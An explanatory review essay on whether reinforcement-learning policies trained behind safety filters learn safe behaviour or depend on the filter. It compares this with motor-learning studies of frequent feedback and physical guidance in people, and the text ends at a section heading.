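# Do policies trained under external safety filters internalize safe behavior or depend on the filter?

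## What a safety filter does to a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule the program uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to earn more reward in the long run.

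*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) points out that trial and error is riskier on a factory floor than in a video game, because a robot arm that tries everything once may damage itself or nearby machines, or hurt people. Engineers can subtract reward for harmful actions, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a trained agent acting on its best current knowledge may pick an unsafe action. Many designers therefore put a separate component, called a safety filter, between the policy and the world. The filter checks every action the policy proposes and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones before they take effect. Some researchers call it a shield or run time assurance.

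A good filter keeps the system safe while the filter is running, but its effect on the policy is less clear. After a million filtered steps, the policy may propose safe actions by itself, or it may still propose dangerous ones that the filter catches every time.

### The training loop with a filter in it

In each filtered training step, the policy proposes an action. The filter checks the action against the current state and either passes it or substitutes a safer one. The environment responds to the executed action, which may differ from the proposed one, and the learning algorithm receives the resulting reward and next state.

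When the filter replaces a proposed action, the learning algorithm still has to record the step. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the usual record for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's own choices. It contains the state, the *proposed* action, and the next state and reward that followed from the *executed* action. An unsafe proposal can therefore be recorded with a good outcome. Designers sometimes subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, so that the data show some trace of the correction.

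Könighofer and colleagues point out that as long as the filter's rules stay fixed, the filter and the environment together behave like one new environment. An algorithm that would find a good policy in the original environment will also find one in the new environment, where the agent cannot crash. They list this as a benefit because the filter enforces the safety rule at run time, so the agent need not learn it and designers can write a simpler reward. But if the filter is later removed, an agent that never learned the rule may break it.

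### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a small delivery vehicle in a corridor must stay at least 20 cm from the wall on its right and is currently 50 cm away. The policy sets the vehicle's speed along the corridor and its speed toward the wall. At this distance, the filter allows at most 0.3 metres per second toward the wall. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 works on filtered learning with hard guarantees and sorts them by what the filter does with an unsafe action.

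**Masking** removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. Suppose the vehicle can move toward the wall at 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 metres per second. The mask removes the two fastest speeds, and the algorithm rescales the probabilities of the other two. A policy that gave 40 percent to each fast speed and 10 percent to each slow one now chooses each slow speed half the time. Someone watching the vehicle would not see that the policy had put 80 percent of its probability on unsafe speeds. Masking requires a list of every safe action in each state, which is easy to make for four speeds but much harder for a continuous range.

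**Replacement** discards an unsafe action chosen by the policy and uses a different one. If the policy proposes 0.8, a backup controller might stop the vehicle. Some designs draw a random safe action instead. In either case, the substitute need not resemble the proposed action. Hamilton and colleagues use the engineering name "simplex" for the version with a backup controller.

**Projection** executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. A proposal of 0.8 toward the wall becomes 0.3, and the speed along the corridor stays as it was. In symbols, the filter solves

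$$u_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ being safe.}$$

When a safety filter replaces proposed actions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 each with 0.3, the learner gets the same result for quite different mistakes. This effect is called action aliasing.

### How designers build the safety check

A filter needs a set of states from which the system can stay safe from then on, because a system that has broken no rule may already be unable to avoid a collision. For example, a heavier vehicle moving towards the wall at 2 metres per second, with maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared, needs a full metre to stop. If it is half a metre from the wall, it has broken no rule, but it can't avoid hitting the wall. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to get such a set.

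A *precomputed shield* is built from a model of the world with a finite number of states. An algorithm marks the unsafe states, then keeps marking states from which the environment can force the agent into a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield allows any action that is sure to avoid the marked states. Where zero risk is unattainable, designers can instead allow actions that keep the chance of disaster below a threshold over a set number of steps.

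A *control barrier function* gives every state a number, $b(x)$, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast that number may fall. In a simple version with discrete time steps the condition is

$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\, b(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. For the corridor vehicle, let $b$ be the distance to the wall minus 20 cm, so that $b$ is now 0.3 metres. With half-second steps and $\alpha = 0.5$, the vehicle may use up half of its remaining room in one step. That is 0.15 metres in half a second, which gives the limit of 0.3 metres per second. At 30 cm from the wall the limit drops to 0.1, and at 20 cm it reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) combines such a condition with projection, so that the filter changes an existing controller as little as safety permits.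 The filter is cheap to run once somebody has found a valid $b$. For complicated machines, as Schoellig and colleagues note, finding one is hard.

A *predictive filter* checks proposed actions without a complete map of safe states. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the method. At each step, the filter searches for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action and ends, a fixed number of steps later, in a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe. For the vehicle, the plan might be to take the proposed speed for one step and then brake. If such a plan exists, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest action that has one, and if it finds none, it continues with the last plan that worked. This search requires more computation at every step of operation.

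### The filter-off test

An experimenter can find out what a policy has learned by running it without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues evaluated their agents with and without run time assurance, running each final policy 100 times, to detect dependence. A test without the filter has to measure task performance as well as safety violations, because a policy can avoid violations by never moving the vehicle.

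Suppose three vehicles are trained to drive down a corridor with the same projection filter, and all have the same forward speed. After training, the first policy steers along a line just over 20 cm from the wall, the second aims for a line 5 cm from the wall, and the third steers diagonally into the wall. With the filter on, all three end up travelling about 20 cm from the wall and reach the end of the corridor together.

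Then the experimenter switches the filter off. The first vehicle drives as before, safely and competently. The second also arrives, but it spends most of the trip inside the forbidden strip, so it is competent but unsafe. The third hits the wall. It could not do the task without the filter, which had been supplying part of its steering.

The second and third vehicles both show filter dependence, meaning safety or task performance that holds with the filter on and falls without it. The first has passed the test from an ordinary start, but internalized safety also requires the policy to propose safe actions with the filter off in states that the filter kept it out of during training. To check this, someone could nudge the first vehicle to 10 cm from the wall, where it has never been. Steering back out would be evidence of internalized safety, while swerving into the wall would show that it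 drove well only in the part of the corridor where it had practised. Researchers who study human motor learning run similar checks, called retention and transfer tests, after they withdraw a learner's help.

Safe behavior with the filter on cannot replace this test, because a sound filter makes almost any policy behave safely. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) checked their shields on an agent that chose its actions at random, running it for a million episodes of a game in which the player must keep a ball bouncing. They found no violations with all but the coarsest of their shields. They used a random agent because a trained one might have learned to act safely most of the time, which would have tested the shield less thoroughly.

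A log of the filter's corrections is more informative than the vehicle's path, because the filter would rarely correct the first vehicle and would constantly correct the third. But the log covers only the states that the system reaches with the filter on, which don't include the strip beside the wall. A masking filter may leave no corrections to log, because it removes unsafe actions before the policy can choose them.

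### Trained behind a filter, or filtered afterwards

People often confuse filters that are active while a policy learns with filters that engineers add only after training, before deployment. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Brorholt and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during learning and "post-shielding" for one that engineers add later. Könighofer and colleagues use the same two words for the shield's position in the loop, where a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and a post-shield overwrites the agent's choice. A post-shield in this second sense can be active from the start of training.

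When engineers add the filter after training, the policy cannot have learned to depend on it. Removing the filter restores the original policy, which is as safe or unsafe as it was before. With the filter on, however, the policy may repeatedly push against a limit and be stopped, because it never learned to work with the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call this jerky pattern chattering. Performance can also suffer. In a simulated car-following task, the agent that Brorholt and colleagues trained behind the shield had a cost 39 percent lower than the agent that got its shield only after training.

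There are good reasons to train with the filter in place, though the policy may become reliant on it. Whether that matters depends on the deployment plan. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that an agent may become reliant but say this is no problem if the filter stays on, as they assume it will. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports that plan by proving that a policy trained and run behind the same filter can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Under this plan, failing a test with the filter off is not a defect, but the same filter must be present and working whenever the policy runs.

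### Why the filter may be missing

Engineers sometimes remove the filter to save computation. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of robots that share a space. The filter has to keep every pair of robots apart, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size, and it needs the position and proposed action of every robot at once. For 20 robots, one filter calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each control step. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

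*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives two other reasons to disable a shield after training. The shield may be so cautious that it limits performance, and a policy on its own is easier to analyse with formal methods.

A filter can also miss danger while it is running, because its guarantees hold only for the model behind it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an object correctly. Predictive filters have a similar weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. The filter itself can also break down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists what a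 filter needs in operation, including up-to-date estimates of the state, a safe correction that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimization fails. If one of these is missing, the policy's proposed action may be carried out unchanged, and safety then depends on the policy alone.

An engineer who plans to remove a filter can run the filter-off test first, but has no such chance when a filter fails in service. Either way, the filter corrected the policy's proposed actions during training, and now every action the policy proposes takes effect. Gadipudi and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and deployment, and it can be severe. A policy they trained behind the filter with a standard algorithm collided in 98 percent of episodes when run without the filter.

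## Human practice with frequent, reduced and faded feedback

People can also perform well with help and badly without it. A golfer may putt accurately while a coach calls out the error after every stroke, then putt poorly when practising alone. Researchers in motor learning, the study of how people acquire skilled movements, have spent decades trying to separate lasting skill from the temporary effect of help. Their experiments remove the help and then measure performance, as a filter-off test does with a policy.

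### Testing without the help

Most of this work concerns augmented feedback, which is information about a movement from an outside source, such as a coach or a screen. It adds to what learners see and feel for themselves. Feedback about the outcome ("you were 45 milliseconds early") is called knowledge of results, and feedback about the movement itself ("you didn't straighten your arm") is called knowledge of performance.

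*More Feedback Is Better than Less* (Fujii, Lulic and Chen, 2016) describes a typical experiment as starting with an acquisition phase, in which participants practise with feedback. Scores in this phase reflect both what participants have learned and the temporary benefit of the feedback. Participants then take a retention test on the same task without feedback. An immediate test follows shortly after practice, and a delayed one usually comes the next day. Many researchers add a transfer test on a changed task, such as putting to a more distant target.

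The delay between practice and testing affects the results. McKay's (2020) doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, discusses a 2012 review by Kantak and Winstein of experiments that tested people both right after practice and a day later. The two tests often gave different results. Most commonly, groups that had practised in different ways performed similarly at first but differed the next day. In a few cases, the group that did better at first did worse the next day. One reason may be that the memory of a movement keeps stabilising for hours after practice, partly during sleep.

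Researchers generally thought that more feedback was better until they adopted delayed tests. By 1961, as McKay recounts, they considered it settled that people improve with knowledge of results, fail to improve without it, and get worse when it stops. That decline after feedback stops now looks like a possible sign of dependence. Once tests 24 hours after practice became common, many researchers believed that frequent feedback raised practice scores but harmed learning.

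### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter put that belief into a theory now known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback guides the learner to the right movement, so performance improves while the feedback lasts. But a learner who receives feedback after every attempt comes to rely on it and does worse when it stops. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who get feedback on every attempt will do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse on a later test without feedback. This crossover is called the reversal effect.

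One proposed cause is that learners stop attending to their own sensations. Someone learning to putt can compare how a stroke felt with where the ball went, and over time can learn to sense a bad stroke without being told. If a coach gives feedback right after every stroke, the learner has little reason to make that comparison. Without feedback, the learner has to judge the stroke alone. This account fits a 2001 experiment by Guadagnoli and Kohl, cited by McKay, in which frequent feedback led to better learning when participants had to estimate their own error before receiving it.

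The other proposed cause is over-correction. No one repeats a movement perfectly, so even a good golfer's putts scatter around the target. Suppose a golfer already aims correctly, and each putt misses by a random amount $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If the golfer hears about every miss and shifts the aim by the full amount in the opposite direction, the next miss becomes

$$m_{t+1} = e_{t+1} - e_t, \qquad \text{with variance } 2\sigma^2.$$

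The golfer has added the old random error to the new one, so the typical miss is about 41 percent larger than if the golfer had left the aim alone. Schmidt called such adjustments maladaptive short-term corrections. According to the guidance hypothesis, they keep the learner from settling into a stable movement.

A drop after withdrawal does not by itself show that either process took place. In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) discuss a rival explanation, the specificity hypothesis, which treats feedback as part of the practised task. Removing the feedback changes the task, which disrupts people who have never practised without it, while those who practised with reduced feedback are used to its absence. On this view the disruption should be brief, whereas a learner who never developed a sense of error should still lack one the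 next day.

### Reduced and faded schedules

Researchers can reduce feedback evenly, for example by giving it after every third attempt, or fade it by giving it often at first and then less and less. In the best-known experiments, by Winstein and Schmidt (1990), participants practised moving a lever through a set pattern. Chen (2001) describes the feedback schedules used in these experiments in *High Contextual Interference and Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results (KR)*.

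In Winstein and Schmidt's first experiment, one group received knowledge of results after every attempt and the other after two of every six. The group with less feedback was slightly more accurate in retention, but the difference was not significant. Their second and third experiments used a faded schedule, in which the share of attempts with feedback fell from 100 to 25 percent over successive blocks of eight attempts and averaged 50 percent. The group on this schedule made significantly smaller errors in retention than the group with feedback on every attempt.

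These results strongly supported the guidance hypothesis, but they don't show that fading caused the faded group's advantage. Between the first experiment and the later ones, Winstein and Schmidt changed both the schedule and the total amount of feedback. The faded group also finished practice under conditions close to those of the test, so the specificity hypothesis would predict the same advantage.

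Chen's own experiment varied the amount of feedback and its schedule separately. Participants pressed a pedal at the moment the last in a series of lamps lit up. Some never received knowledge of results, while others received it on 30 or 70 percent of attempts, either evenly spread or faded. The group with 30 percent evenly spread did best in retention. It tended to be more accurate than the group given the same amount on a fading schedule, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .06).

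McKay tested a faded feedback schedule in golf putting. A screen hid where the ball stopped, so the 56 participants relied on the experimenter to tell them. Over 50 practice putts, half the participants heard the result of every putt. The rest heard 80 percent of results in the first block of five putts and 20 percent in the last, averaging 50 percent overall. The next day everyone putted without feedback, first to the same target and then to one farther away. McKay found only trivial, non-significant effects of the feedback schedule.

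### Feedback only when the error is large

Bandwidth feedback depends on how well the learner performs, whereas in the schedules above the experimenter decides in advance which attempts will bring feedback. For example, a golf coach might set a tolerance of 10 percent of the distance to the hole and comment only when a putt misses by more than that.

This schedule resembles a safety filter more than the others do, because both step in only when needed. Both kinds of help become rarer as the learner improves, without anyone planning a fading schedule. A golfer who knows the rule can take the coach's silence to mean that the putt was good enough, and Marschall and colleagues suggest that this can reinforce the movement. A policy, however, can learn from a filter's inaction only if its training data or reward shows when the filter stepped in. The golfer also completes the bad putt, whereas a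 filter prevents the bad action, much as a device that physically guides a learner's arm would.

Marschall and colleagues describe a 1995 golf-putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen in which one group received feedback on every putt and a second only when the ball missed by more than 10 percent of the distance. In a third group this tolerance shrank from 20 to 5 percent during practice, and in a fourth it grew from zero to 20 percent. As the guidance hypothesis predicts, the group with feedback on every putt did best during practice, but the group with the fixed 10 percent tolerance, which received the least feedback, did best on both the immediate and the late retention test.

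*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski, 2013) tested the idea on a much harder movement. Thirty acrobats, about 11 years old, learned a round-off followed by a tucked backward somersault. They trained four times a week for sixteen weeks and made 640 attempts each. Coaches told half of them about every error. They told the other half only about errors in a few key elements, such as body position at take-off and landing, which 26 experienced coaches had chosen beforehand. The second group received about 5.5 comments per session, compared with 7.9 for the first.

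The groups did not differ significantly before training. One day after training ended, three judges scored the bandwidth group 6 percent higher, and after a week the gap was 7 percent. The bandwidth group continued to improve without feedback, while the other group barely changed.

Sadowski and colleagues read this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but their own explanation is partly different. They argue that comments on every error overwhelm a gymnast, while comments on the key elements do not. The bandwidth group received advice that was more selective as well as less of it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The size of the effect is also reason for caution. On the judges' scores, the bandwidth group's advantage at both tests was more than three standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. When Sadowski and colleagues compared joint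 angles with those of elite acrobats, the significant differences were smaller, between about 0.8 and 1 standard deviation. Marschall and colleagues pooled experiments on bandwidth feedback with experiments on summaries given after several attempts, and found an advantage of only 0.38 standard deviations shortly after practice and a non-significant 0.14 a day or more later.

### Experiments in which frequent feedback did not hurt

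A person learning a complicated movement may need help to work out what went wrong. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, tested this on a ski simulator, a machine on which people make side-to-side slalom movements. They first followed eight people over six days of practice and found that experts apply force relatively late in each movement. Then 27 new participants practised for two days. One group received feedback on the timing of their force during every attempt, another during half of the attempts, and a third received none.

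On the third day, without feedback, people who had practised with constant feedback applied force later, and so more expertly, than those who had practised with none. The 50 percent group fell in between. The guidance hypothesis predicts the opposite order. However, the significant difference was between constant feedback and none, so the evidence that constant feedback works better than 50 percent feedback is weaker.

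Fujii and colleagues directly compared feedback on 100 and 50 percent of practice attempts. Twenty blindfolded participants learned to reach for a target with an unusual arm movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone sounded during the movement and grew louder as the joints strayed from the target pattern. Half the participants heard it on all 100 attempts and half on every other attempt. Both groups improved. Without the tone, the group that had always heard it made smaller errors, both immediately after practice and the next day. The two groups also varied equally from attempt to attempt, so there was no sign of the over-correction that the guidance hypothesis predicts.

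This result is striking because constant feedback during the movement ought to be the easiest kind to rely on. The use of sound may partly explain it. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues, 2024) describes a brain-imaging study by Ronsse and colleagues that compared visual with auditory feedback. People who practised with visual feedback showed increased activity in sensory areas, and traces of the increase remained after the feedback was removed. Those who practised with sound showed reduced activity, which Ronsse and colleagues associated with less reliance on the feedback.

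The best feedback frequency may also depend on where the feedback directs attention. McKay discusses a 2002 experiment in which Wulf and colleagues worded feedback in two ways. Less frequent feedback led to better learning when the wording drew attention to the learner's own body, but frequent feedback was better when it drew attention to the effect of the movement. The guidance hypothesis does not explain why the wording would reverse the result.

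Marco-Ahulló and colleagues themselves used visual feedback, and they count their result as support for the hypothesis. Sixty young adults stood on a seesaw that tipped forwards and back and tried to keep it level. They made twelve 30-second practice attempts, and a screen showed them how far they were from balance on every attempt, two out of three, one out of three, or none. Everyone was tested without the screen before practice, straight afterwards and a day later.

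Only the 67 percent group balanced significantly better after practice than before, and it kept the gain the next day. The 100 percent group did not improve, and got worse between the first test after practice and the next day, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 33 percent group did not improve significantly either. The groups did not differ significantly from one another on any test, so the experiment doesn't show that practising with 67 percent feedback led to better balance than practising with 100 percent. On the transfer test, with a seesaw that tipped sideways, no group improved and the groups did not differ.

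### The experiments taken together

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so a meta-analysis is more informative than any one of them. Marschall and colleagues statistically pooled 40 studies. During practice, groups with reduced feedback did worse than groups with full feedback by 0.21 standard deviations. Soon after practice, they did better by 0.15, but this difference was not statistically significant. At least a day later, they did better by a statistically significant 0.22.

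Marschall and colleagues did not trust this result, although it looks like a weak version of the predicted reversal. They had excluded many studies that reported too few statistics, and most of those studies did not support the hypothesis. On late retention, 15 of the 25 included studies supported it, compared with only 4 of the 23 excluded ones. They calculated that just three more studies with no effect would reduce the late advantage to below 0.2, the level they treated as weak. Their over-correction results did not support the hypothesis any better, because people who had received full feedback were more consistent shortly after practice.

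The advantage of reduced feedback was also limited to certain conditions. It reached 0.38 on late retention in simple laboratory tasks, but sports showed no systematic pattern. The advantage was largest, at 0.55, after more than 90 practice attempts. Weaker studies supported the reversal more than better ones did.

A later preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, tested whether the effect depends on when retention is measured. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked necessary data, even after the researchers wrote to authors and measured values from published graphs, so they could calculate effects for only 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate retention and 0.21 on delayed retention, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .47).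 If the delayed figure were exactly right, a random person from the reduced-feedback group would outscore one from the full-feedback group about 56 percent of the time.

In the largest analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2021), McKay, Hussien and colleagues examined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay, and the effect did not change significantly between those times. Results varied widely between studies, but none of the differences in experimental method that they examined explained the variation.

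They also found that the studies were severely underpowered, with too few participants to reliably detect an effect of plausible size. A standard calculation shows that an experiment needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Fujii and colleagues had ten per group, and the gymnastics and seesaw experiments had fifteen. With ten per group, a difference must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, so a significant effect found in a small experiment is usually an overestimate. This weakens the results in favour of frequent feedback as much as those against it.

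Selective reporting can make research like this look much more convincing than it is. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues summarise a recent meta-analysis on feedback frequency, saying that about three in four studies had too little statistical power and that the literature may be biased towards conclusive results. McKay's thesis reports an example from related research on letting learners make choices during practice. Published experiments showed an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations, while unpublished ones showed almost none. After a correction for selective reporting, the overall estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

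Reviews of particular groups of learners are no clearer. Van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues (2022), in *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped*, reviewed experiments with children, including eight on reduced feedback. They found conflicting evidence or none for most comparisons of accuracy. Physiotherapists interviewed for *Vibrotactile Feedback Strategies for Trunk-Stabilizing Exercises in a Home-Based Scenario* still recommended giving less feedback, partly to keep patients from depending on a feedback device.

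The guidance hypothesis is therefore plausible but unproven. The pooled results don't rule out a small advantage for people who practise with less feedback, and this advantage may be larger in simple tasks with long practice. But they give no good reason to expect that frequent feedback will generally leave people dependent on it. Marschall and colleagues conclude more modestly that a coach can skip feedback on some attempts without harming what people learn.

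## Human practice with physical guidance, and what it predicts for machines

Some help goes beyond feedback and changes the movement itself, as when a tennis coach holds a beginner's arm and guides it through the swing. Researchers call this physical guidance, or haptic guidance when a machine supplies the force through a handle such as a joystick or steering wheel. Like a safety filter, it can prevent an error without alerting the learner to it.

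### How guidance hides an error from the learner

Some guidance systems closely resemble filters. *Implementation and Analysis of Shared-Control Guidance Paradigms for Improved Robot-Mediated Training* (Powell, 2010) describes virtual fixtures, simulated barriers that keep a person's hand out of forbidden parts of a workspace. A trainee surgeon, for example, might feel a firm wall whenever the instrument drifts towards a blood vessel. Other systems use shared control, in which the machine adds force to the person's, often pulling harder the farther the hand strays from the right path.

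Both kinds of guidance can slow learning even when the learner tries hard throughout. Suppose someone habitually steers 10 mm to the left of a line and, after each attempt, corrects half of the visible error. Without guidance, the error shrinks to 5 mm after one attempt and to about 0.6 mm after four. If a machine removes 90 percent of every deviation, the hand strays only 1 mm on the first attempt, so the learner corrects by only 0.5 mm. After four attempts the hand is still within 1 mm of the line, but the learner is aiming about 8 mm to the left of it, and most of that error will appear as soon as the guidance ends. If the machine removed the whole deviation, the learner would have nothing to correct and would keep aiming 10 mm to the left.

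Another problem, according to Powell, is that a person who moves a handle while a machine pulls on it feels the pull and the task together and may be unable to tell them apart. Someone who practises mostly this way learns to control a slightly different device. Powell cites an experiment by Crespo and Reinkensmeyer in which people who had trained with guidance responded to it as a disturbance instead of following its example.

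### Experiments that removed the guidance

In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had participants practise moving to a target with either physical guidance or feedback on their results (knowledge of results), given either frequently or on a fading schedule. Participants who had practised with frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test. On the transfer test, those who had received frequent help of either kind were the least accurate. Winstein and colleagues took these results as support for the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that learners will rely most on the help that guides them most strongly.

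More practice does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Negative efficacy of fixed gain error reducing shared control for training*, Li, Patoğlu and O'Malley (2009) trained people for a month on a target-hitting task in a virtual environment. One group practised without the controller, while two others spent different amounts of each session with a controller that reduced their errors and was kept at a constant setting. By the end of the month, guidance had harmed unguided performance at both amounts of exposure.

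Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, also tested the opposite of guidance. They asked 27 adults to trace a winding curve on a screen with a stylus attached to a small robot arm. Nine practised without added forces. For another nine, a spring-like force pulled the stylus back whenever it strayed beyond a narrow band around the curve. For the remaining nine, the force pushed the stylus farther off course. The researchers planned for everyone to trace the curve 100 times and see a picture of their own trace after each attempt.

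Practice with the error-reducing force looked very successful. People in that group took 9.6 seconds per trace, compared with 16.4 seconds for those who practiced without added forces, and were about as accurate. The average error was more than twice as large with the error-increasing force.

| Practice condition | Time per trace in practice | Average error in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Error-reducing force | 9.6 s | 0.82 mm |
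| No added force | 16.4 s | 0.85 mm |
| Error-increasing force | 15.3 s | 2.03 mm |

Ten minutes later, everyone traced the curve without added forces, and the error-reducing group was less accurate than both of the others. The next day it was still less accurate than the error-increasing group, but no longer significantly less accurate than the unassisted group. On a mirror image of the curve, it was again less accurate than both groups, though the difference from the unassisted group was not significant under a stricter statistical check. The groups also did not differ significantly the next day on a score that combined speed and accuracy. The evidence that reducing errors through guidance is worse than enlarging them is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than ordinary practice.

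In the error-reducing group, the force was active for 45 percent of each trace in the first quarter of practice and 43 percent in the last. People became faster but hardly learned to stay inside the band. Williams and colleagues suggest that participants may have traced quickly without much care because they knew the device would keep them on course. In an earlier experiment they describe, people practised turning to a set angle with a physical block at the target, and reported moving there quickly without concentrating on stopping.

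A similar pattern appeared in surgical training. In *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification*, Oquendo, Coad and colleagues (2023) had novices use the controls of a surgical robot to move a virtual ring along a curved wire without touching it. Of the 38 people analysed, 13 practised with forces that pushed their hands towards the ideal position, 13 with forces that pushed their hands away from it, and 12 with no added forces. After four days of practice, everyone worked without added forces on the fifth day.

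The guided group did best on every measure throughout practice. On the final day, working without guidance, it had the worst combined score for time and error, and was significantly worse than the unassisted group (p = .034). Oquendo and colleagues counted only the last five of that day's 20 attempts, so the guided group had already had 15 attempts to adjust. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved since their first attempts, which weakens the evidence for lasting harm.

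These experiments are as small as many of the feedback studies, so any significant effects they found are probably overestimates too.

### Guidance that acts only at a boundary

Most safety filters intervene only when an action crosses a limit. *Haptic Assistance That Restricts the Use of Redundant Solutions Is Detrimental* (Lokesh and Ranganathan, 2020) tested guidance that works the same way. Sixty students steered a cursor as fast as they could along a W-shaped track 6 mm wide. The cursor was midway between their hands, so they could keep it on the track with many combinations of hand positions.

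For two of the five groups, a spring-like force acted only when the cursor left the track. For two others, the force held each hand to its own prescribed path, even when a deviation would not have moved the cursor off the track. In each pair, the strength setting of the force stayed constant across all ten practice blocks for one group and fell steadily for the other. The fifth group, whose data came from an earlier experiment, practised without assistance.

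At the end of practice, all four guided groups scored higher than the unassisted group. In the test without guidance, none did, and three scored significantly lower than the unassisted group. The exception was the group with fading guidance on the cursor alone. Guidance on the cursor led to better scores than guidance on each hand. Lokesh and Ranganathan argue that people learn less when they cannot vary how they reach the same result. If this carries over to machines, a filter that permits every safe action should interfere less with learning than one that imposes a single approved action.

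All five groups improved substantially, and the groups with guidance on the cursor ended fairly close to the unassisted group. Lokesh and Ranganathan therefore suggest that guidance may be useful where large errors are unsafe even in training. Avoiding such errors is also the usual reason for training a robot behind a filter, and in these cases unassisted practice may not be an option. A guided learner could still learn enough, even if it learned less than an unassisted one would.

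### Slacking and assist-as-needed control

Rehabilitation robots move a patient's arm or leg through exercises after a stroke or other injury. Their designers have to prevent "slacking", in which people make less effort when the robot helps. Powell cites a study by Israel and colleagues, which found that people guided through a task tend to become passive and use less energy than when they perform it alone.

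A simple model shows how slacking can develop while the movement looks perfect. Suppose it takes 10 units of force to hold a leg in the right position. On attempt $n$ the patient supplies $h_n$, the robot supplies $r_n$, and the shortfall is $e_n = 10 - h_n - r_n$. On the next attempt, the patient keeps 90 percent of the previous effort and adds half of the last shortfall:

$$h_{n+1} = 0.9\,h_n + 0.5\,e_n.$$

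Without a robot, the patient's effort settles at about 8.3 units and the leg hangs slightly too low. If a robot then supplies exactly what is missing on every attempt, the leg stays in the right position. Nothing prompts the patient to push harder, so their effort falls by a tenth each time. After 20 attempts, the patient supplies about 1 unit and the robot about 9.

Assist-as-needed control is designed to keep the patient working. Some versions apply no force while the error is small and push in proportion to it once it grows. Others make the robot reduce its force faster than the patient does. If the robot in the example kept half of its previous force and added half of the shortfall, the patient's effort would settle at about 7.1 units and the robot's at 1.4. The remaining shortfall of 1.4 would keep prompting the patient to push. A projection filter also intervenes only when needed, but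 it then supplies the whole correction, and in this respect it is more like the robot that leaves no error.

The Lokomat is a robotic exoskeleton that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill. In randomised trials by Hornby and colleagues (2008) and Hidler and colleagues (2009), stroke patients who trained with therapists gained more walking speed than those who trained in the robot. Hornby's therapists helped only as much as each patient needed, while the robot guided the legs through a symmetrical walking pattern. Later Cochrane reviews by Mehrholz and colleagues, however, found that people are more likely to walk independently if they receive machine-assisted walking training in addition to physiotherapy, and that those who cannot yet walk seem to benefit most. The two trials had mainly used the robot to replace a therapist's help, which is a harder test for the robot.

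Results for arm training are also mixed. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a comparison in which stroke patients who trained with a robot improved significantly, but no more than those who trained without one. The review also reports that training that enlarged people's errors improved their reaching and walking in the short term, in ways that practice without the enlarged errors did not. The long-term value of these improvements was unknown.

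### Tasks and learners that benefited from guidance

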